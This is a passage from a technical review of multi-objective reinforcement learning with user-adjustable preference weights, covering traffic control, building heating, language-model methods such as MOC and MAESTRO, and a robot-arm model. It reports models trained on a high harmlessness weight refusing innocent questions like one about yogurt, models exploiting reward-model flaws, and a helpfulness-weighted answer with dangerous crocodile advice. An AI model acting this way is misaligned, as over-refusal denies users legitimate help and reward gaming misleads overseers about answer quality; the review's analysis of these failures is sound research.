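Another approach is to reduce the number of objectives. *Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Park and Sung, 2025) tests this on traffic lights at a junction with 16 incoming lanes, where each lane's waiting time is an objective. The method learns four weighted averages of the 16 rewards and uses them to train an agent with envelope Q-learning. The hypervolume, measured on the original 16 objectives, was 37.9 times as large as without the reduction. Gains multiply across the 16 objectives, so an improvement of about 26% per lane, measured from the reference point, is enough to produce that increase.

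A policy that is optimal for the compressed rewards is provably also Pareto-optimal for the original ones, as long as each of the four averages gives every lane at least a little weight. Because of this requirement, the four new weights cannot put all the weight on one lane, and they cannot reproduce many other combinations of the original 16 weights. The new weights also have no names, such as "northern left-turn lane", that would tell a traffic engineer what they control.

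### Nine dials

D3PO's building task has nine objectives, and it isn't obvious how a person would use nine weights to control the agent. If the weights all start at 0.11, raising one to 0.30 lowers each of the other eight to about 0.09. If the building then gets colder, the user can't easily tell which of the nine changes caused it.

However, the nine objectives are the same three repeated on each of three floors. The user could set one dial for each of the three, such as energy cost, and have the software divide each weight equally among the floors. With weights in steps of 0.1, that would reduce the number of settings from 43,758 to 66. A second set of three dials could set how much each floor matters, bringing the total to 4,356 combinations. The user could no longer ask for low energy use on one floor and steady temperatures on another, but each dial would still be easy to understand.

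Choosing from a few solutions might suit many people better than setting weights. *Few for Many* (2024) extends Tchebycheff scalarisation to find a small set of solutions that together serve many objectives. The method is for general optimisation and isn't specific to reinforcement learning, but a building manager could choose among five such heating plans by comparing their predicted costs and temperatures. The manager could also compare plans in pairs and let an algorithm infer the nine weights.

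The weights need testing no matter who or what sets them. Trying each of the nine weights at 11 values, while shrinking the others in proportion, takes only 99 runs. This can reveal a weight that has no effect or the opposite of the intended effect, but only for the mix of other weights used in the test. A weight that works when the other eight are equal may fail when one of them is already at 0.8.

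## Language models and robot models that take weights as input

Chatbots face trade-offs too. When someone asks how to get close to a crocodile, a chatbot can give practical advice, make a joke or refuse to answer. Developers usually settle such trade-offs with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score. The language model then acts as the policy. It receives a prompt x and writes an answer y, and training maximises

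$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The first term is the score. The second keeps the model close to its earlier version, so that it doesn't produce strange text that happens to score well.

When a language model is trained with one reward model, every user gets the balance between objectives that the developer chose. In *One Model for All*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) train one language model with several reward models and let the user set a weight for each, a method they call multi-objective control (MOC).

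### Merged models and scores in the prompt

*Preference-Controlled Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Conditional Text Generation* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early text generator with adjustable preferences, which let users trade fidelity against variety in image captions and paraphrases.

Rewarded soups, also from 2023, needs no weights during training. It fine-tunes one copy of a language model for each reward and then averages their parameters. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, write this as

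$$\theta(\mathbf{w}) = \sum_i w_i\,\theta_i$$

With weights of (0.7, 0.3), each parameter in the mixture is 70% of its value in the first copy plus 30% of its value in the second. Because the copies share a starting point, averaging them is more likely to work than averaging unrelated networks, but the mixtures are not tested during training.

Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, tested how closely merging models matches training one directly at the desired preference weights. They merged models trained at weights only 0.2 apart, which should be easier than merging two extremes. In five of ten comparisons, they found no detectable difference. But with a weight of 0.9 on helpfulness, the merged model's helpfulness score was far from the directly trained model's.

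Rewards-in-Context (RiC), a 2024 method, trains a single model to imitate example answers, with each answer's scores written into the prompt. When a user sets weights, the software converts them into target scores and writes those into the prompt. He et al. argue that imitation limits how much RiC can improve its answers.

### What MOC optimises

MOC writes the weights themselves in front of the user's question, each after a marker that identifies its reward. For each training prompt, it draws one of 11 weight vectors, from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.1. It then maximises

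$$c_1\,\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{J} \;-\; c_2 \max\left(0,\ \mathrm{MSE}(\bar{\mathbf{R}}, \mathbf{w}) - 0.1\right)$$

**J** contains the RLHF objective for each reward model, so the first part is the usual weighted sum. The second part penalises the model for differences between its average rewards, $\bar{\mathbf{R}}$, and the weights, measured by the mean squared difference (MSE).

He and colleagues illustrate the reason for the penalty with a simulated fisherman who can either fish or gather wood at each step. Each attempt succeeds half the time, so 200 steps bring in about 100 items however the fisherman divides his time. With a weight of 0.6 on wood, the weighted sum is highest when he gathers only wood. MOC's agent instead divides its time roughly in the requested proportions. He and colleagues present the all-wood result as a failure to follow the weights, which MOC's penalty uses as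 targets. However, that result is correct if the weights are exchange rates.

For language models, the targets are odd. MOC rescales each reward so that an average answer scores 1 and an answer two standard deviations below average scores 0. With equal weights, the penalty therefore aims for answers one standard deviation below average on both rewards. Only the weighted sum pushes for good answers. He and colleagues tested the two parts separately on a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters:

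| Training objective | Hypervolume | Kendall's rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts | **10.9** | **0.96** |
| Weighted sum only | 6.3 | 0.56 |
| Penalty only | 1.9 | 0.02 |

The penalty, called the controllability objective, produced almost no control on its own but helped a great deal when combined with the weighted sum.

The coefficients c₁ and c₂ sum to one, and MOC recalculates them during training to find an update that improves both parts. Doing this exactly would require a separate gradient for each objective, which takes a lot of computation in a large network. MOC instead uses the advantages PPO has already computed, so it needs about as much computation as RLHF with one reward. He et al. trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on a single A6000 graphics card. To fit it into memory, they stored the model at reduced precision and trained only a low-rank adapter, a small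 set of added parameters.

### How well MOC follows its weights

The main tests pair the helpfulness objective with either humour or harmlessness. "Separate training" means using ordinary RLHF to train a new model for each of five weight settings.

| Method | Models per pair | Rank correlation (humour, harmlessness) | Hypervolume (humour, harmlessness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOC | 1 | 1.00, 1.00 | **14.2**, **10.2** |
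| RiC | 1 | 0.78, 0.91 | 6.7, 9.3 |
| Rewarded soups | 2 | 1.00, 0.96 | 6.1, 8.9 |
| Separate training | 5 | 1.00, 1.00 | 6.8, 9.0 |

He et al. say that MOC significantly outperforms all the baselines on control, but separate training matches it and rewarded soups almost does. MOC has a clearer advantage in hypervolume, though models trained for one setting each did surprisingly worse than MOC on humour and helpfulness. They had only five points to cover the front, compared with MOC's 11, and may also have needed different training settings.

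The correlation in this table is based on ranking the results by their direction from a fixed reference point. That direction depends on the balance between the two rewards, so one reward could move the wrong way without lowering the correlation, as long as the balance still shifted as requested.

MOC also scored 1.00 on four random groups of weights it hadn't seen in training, for both pairs of objectives. RiC scored between 0.6 and 1.0. This is a mild test, because the new weights were whole percentages and never more than 0.05 away from a training weight.

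With all three objectives, He and colleagues did measure each reward separately, at 11 settings. MOC's correlations were 0.83 for harmlessness, 0.65 for humour and 0.51 for helpfulness, compared with 0.23, 0.43 and 0.34 for RiC. Even a perfect agent can have correlations below 1 here, so it isn't clear how much room for improvement remains.

### Newer methods

Lee and colleagues write the weights in plain English, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and add a short description of each objective. During training, their method, MAESTRO, regularly checks which weight settings give the lowest utility and draws similar settings more often.

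No fixed way of drawing the weights worked in every case. Drawing mostly balanced weights gave good results for harmlessness and helpfulness, but it made the range of outcomes collapse for humour and helpfulness.

The next table compares the methods on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Bone Soups is a version of rewarded soups that trains models on mixed rewards and then merges the models. Panacea uses the preference weights to set the strength of parts of an adapter. The utility is what the model achieves at the user's requested weights.

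| Method | Graphics card hours | Utility, harmless–helpful | Utility, humour–helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | **9.0** | **1.32** | **1.51** |
| Bone Soups | at least 18.8 | 1.12 | 1.23 |
| Rewarded soups | 18.5 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| RiC | 20.1 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Panacea | 20.4 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Training a separate model for each of 11 settings took 102 hours. On a summarising task, MAESTRO came only third in utility, but the two objectives there hardly conflicted. Lee and colleagues didn't compare MAESTRO with MOC.

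Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, did, using their own version of MOC. Their method, LambdaMix, keeps the original language model fixed and gives each objective its own adapter. If $W_0$ is one of the model's parameter matrices and $B_iA_i$ is the adapter for objective i, the model uses

$$W(\mathbf{w}) = W_0 + k\sum_i w_i\,B_iA_i$$

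where k is a constant. This looks like rewarded soups, but LambdaMix trains the adapters together while the weights vary, so the mixtures themselves get practice.

Karouzos and Aletras tested Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, by raising the weight on helpfulness from 0 to 1 in ten steps. For each objective, they measured the gap between the highest and lowest average scores and counted the steps where the score fell even though the objective's weight had risen.

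| Method | Range, helpfulness | Range, harmlessness | Wrong-way steps (helpfulness, harmlessness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LambdaMix | **1.93** | **1.98** | 1, 0 |
| Weights in the prompt | 0.30 | 0.38 | 3, 2 |

Both methods were trained with the weights, so weights in a prompt can have little effect even after training. The new version of MOC responded less than the prompt method did on this model. It came closer to LambdaMix on a smaller model, where its ranges were 0.58 and 0.30 and LambdaMix's were 0.79 and 0.32. These results suggest that MOC's perfect correlations may not carry over to other models and training setups. They don't contradict the original results, because Karouzos and Aletras changed MOC's training algorithm to match their own.

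### When a higher score isn't what the user wanted

A robot's speed is easy to measure, but helpfulness, harmlessness and humour are scored by learned models, and the names of these scores can be misleading. The humour score in MAESTRO comes from a classifier. According to Lee and colleagues, this classifier favours brief, casual replies over long explanations, so a user who raises the weight on humour may just get shorter answers.

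MOC's published examples show the same problem. With all the weight on humour, its advice about the crocodile was to wear a really big hat, which is recognisably a joke. With all the weight on helpfulness, it suggested approaching slowly or throwing food as a distraction, which sounds practical but is dangerous.

A worse flaw in the harmlessness score is that it can reward refusals to answer innocent questions. With a high weight on harmlessness, the models that Lee and colleagues trained refused such questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training gave these refusals high scores, while another harmlessness model gave them low ones. The weight was working as designed, but a user who raised it to make the assistant careful would also make it unhelpful.

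Rescoring answers with reward models not used in training is therefore a good test. When Lee and colleagues did this, MAESTRO stayed ahead of the other methods, but RiC's results collapsed. The correlations and hypervolumes for MOC also rely on reward models, and human evaluation would be stronger evidence, as He and colleagues acknowledge.

Text length can also distort the scores. Tsoi and Dönmez trained models on UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers rated by GPT-4. The models scored worse than their starting point on honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following at every weight, which looked like a conflict with helpfulness. But the models also wrote long, repetitive answers, averaging about 970 words in some cases. When Tsoi and Dönmez blocked repetition, without retraining, the answers became less than half as long and the scores for both objectives rose by 0.10 to 0.15. The answers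 may have improved, or the reward model may just give repetitive text lower scores. Either way, much of the apparent conflict came from how the models generated text.

Other objectives barely differ. In HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings, helpfulness and correctness favoured different answers in fewer than 3% of pairs. The two scores had a correlation of 0.98 on the starting model's answers, and training improved both at every weight. Tsoi and Dönmez conclude that a dial between them would be "a false choice". Helpfulness and brevity favoured different answers in 77% of pairs, so a dial between those two makes sense.

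### Side effects of written requests

People usually steer language models with written instructions. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) tested how precisely this works by asking models to rewrite texts. It used fixed formulas to measure reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Each request named three of these qualities, using phrases such as "slightly more formal", and the fourth was supposed to stay the same. The main test had 64 texts with 32 requests each.

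They separate two kinds of error. Suppose a user wants a text to be 0.3 harder to read, on a scale from 0 to 1, with no change in formality. The model makes it 0.2 harder and 0.2 more formal. It has fallen short by 0.1 out of 0.3, so its miscalibration is 0.33. The side effect is the unwanted movement divided by the total movement:

$$\frac{0.2}{\sqrt{0.2^2 + 0.2^2}} \approx 0.71$$

The best model in the study, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, had a median side effect of 0.718, which means its rewrites typically went about 46 degrees away from the requested direction. Larger and newer models were better at judging how much to change, but their side effects were nearly as large.

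Part of the problem is that the models change some qualities together. When asked only to make a text more difficult, Llama 3.3 also made it more formal. Its overall error was 0.40 when the user wanted difficulty and formality to move in the same direction, and 0.54 when the user wanted them to move in opposite directions. More detailed instructions reduced miscalibration in a smaller Llama model, but large side effects remained.

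Chang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter model to reduce the total error in just two qualities, difficulty and formality. The average error fell from 0.30 to 0.12, compared with 0.21 for the best of 128 attempts by the untrained model. But the average side effect rose slightly, from 0.147 to 0.160. This second comparison favors the untrained model, because it copied 13% of the texts unchanged, and a copy has no side effects.

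They also report that training almost removed the difference in side effects between requests for matching and opposite changes. This was mainly because side effects rose from 0.216 to 0.322 on matching changes, which are the easier requests. Side effects on opposite changes fell only slightly, from 0.330 to 0.317.

The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) tests steering methods more broadly, measuring whether they also change a model's fluency, knowledge, mathematical ability or safety.

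Studies of numeric weights should also measure side effects. Moving weight from harmlessness to helpfulness should change both scores without making the answers ungrammatical or wrong. Hypervolume and rank correlations can't detect such side effects because they cover only the qualities that have a weight.

### Weights or words

He et al. point out that developers generally fix a language model's preferences in advance, which leaves users little fine-grained control. Unlike weights, written instructions let a user ask for things that no reward model measures, such as an answer in the style of a letter, but an instruction like "a bit funnier" doesn't specify how much funnier the answer should be.

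Putting percentages into an instruction doesn't solve this by itself. When Lee and colleagues varied the percentages in prompts to a model without MAESTRO's training, its answers barely changed. The trained model's answers covered a range four to five times as wide, even on a pair of objectives it hadn't trained on. It had apparently learned something general about following percentages, although the new pair and the training pair both included helpfulness.

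*MATO* (2026) compared methods that use reward models in training with methods that use written preferences. The reward-model methods gave smoother trade-offs as the weights changed, but their answers were generally worse, and they were more likely to exploit flaws in the reward models. Written preferences gave poor control over the balance between preferences. MATO's own method needs no training. It handles each written preference separately and combines the resulting next-word predictions according to the user's weights.

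People can also write normally and have software translate their words into weights. He et al. suggest this for MOC, and the supermarket robot already works this way.

### A robot model with instructions and weights

*MO-VLA* (Yang, Wu and Jing, 2026) presents a vision-language-action model that controls a simulated robot arm. The model takes the task as words and the manner of carrying it out as weights. If a user says "Open the drawer carefully", a small language model splits this into the task "open the drawer" and weights of 0.3 for efficiency and 0.7 for safety.

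The efficiency reward adds a bonus for completing the task and subtracts a penalty for each step. The safety reward is higher for low energy use and smooth movement. It doesn't directly measure collisions or force on nearby people, so "gentleness" would be a better name.

MO-VLA first learns to imitate expert demonstrations, without any weights. It then freezes the part that processes images and language, which has about 3 billion parameters, and trains the part that chooses actions with multi-objective reinforcement learning. The weights enter by rescaling and shifting the values h inside this second part:

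$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}} = \boldsymbol{\delta}(\mathbf{w}) \odot \mathbf{h} + \boldsymbol{\beta}(\mathbf{w})$$

The symbol ⊙ means that each value has its own multiplier. At the start of the second stage, the multipliers are close to 1 and the shifts close to 0, so the robot behaves as it did after imitation. It therefore doesn't have to relearn how to open a drawer while it learns what the weights mean. A penalty that weakens during training also keeps the robot's actions close to the imitated ones.

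On eight simulated tasks, such as opening a door or using a hammer, these are the average success rates:

| Method | Average success | Range across tasks |
|---|---|---|
| MO-VLA, averaged over different weights | **90%** | 79–100% |
| iRe-VLA (same idea with one reward) | 88% | 80–100% |
| Imitation only | 64% | 55–80% |
| Learning from images without demonstrations | 57% | 12–100% |

Adding weights therefore didn't noticeably reduce success, which is a real risk when efficiency is the only objective that pays for finishing the task.

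The evidence of control comes from one task, opening a drawer. Yang, Wu and Jing tried five instructions, from "rapidly" to "precisely", and the efficiency and safety returns shifted steadily from one extreme to the other. At the extremes, the returns were close to those of models trained for only one objective. They did not run this test on the other seven tasks or on a real robot.

It is also unclear whether rescaling is a better way to supply the preference weights than adding them to the input. The version that adds them to the input did much worse, but it also had to train its action network from scratch because the pretrained one no longer fitted. The comparison does show that pretraining matters.
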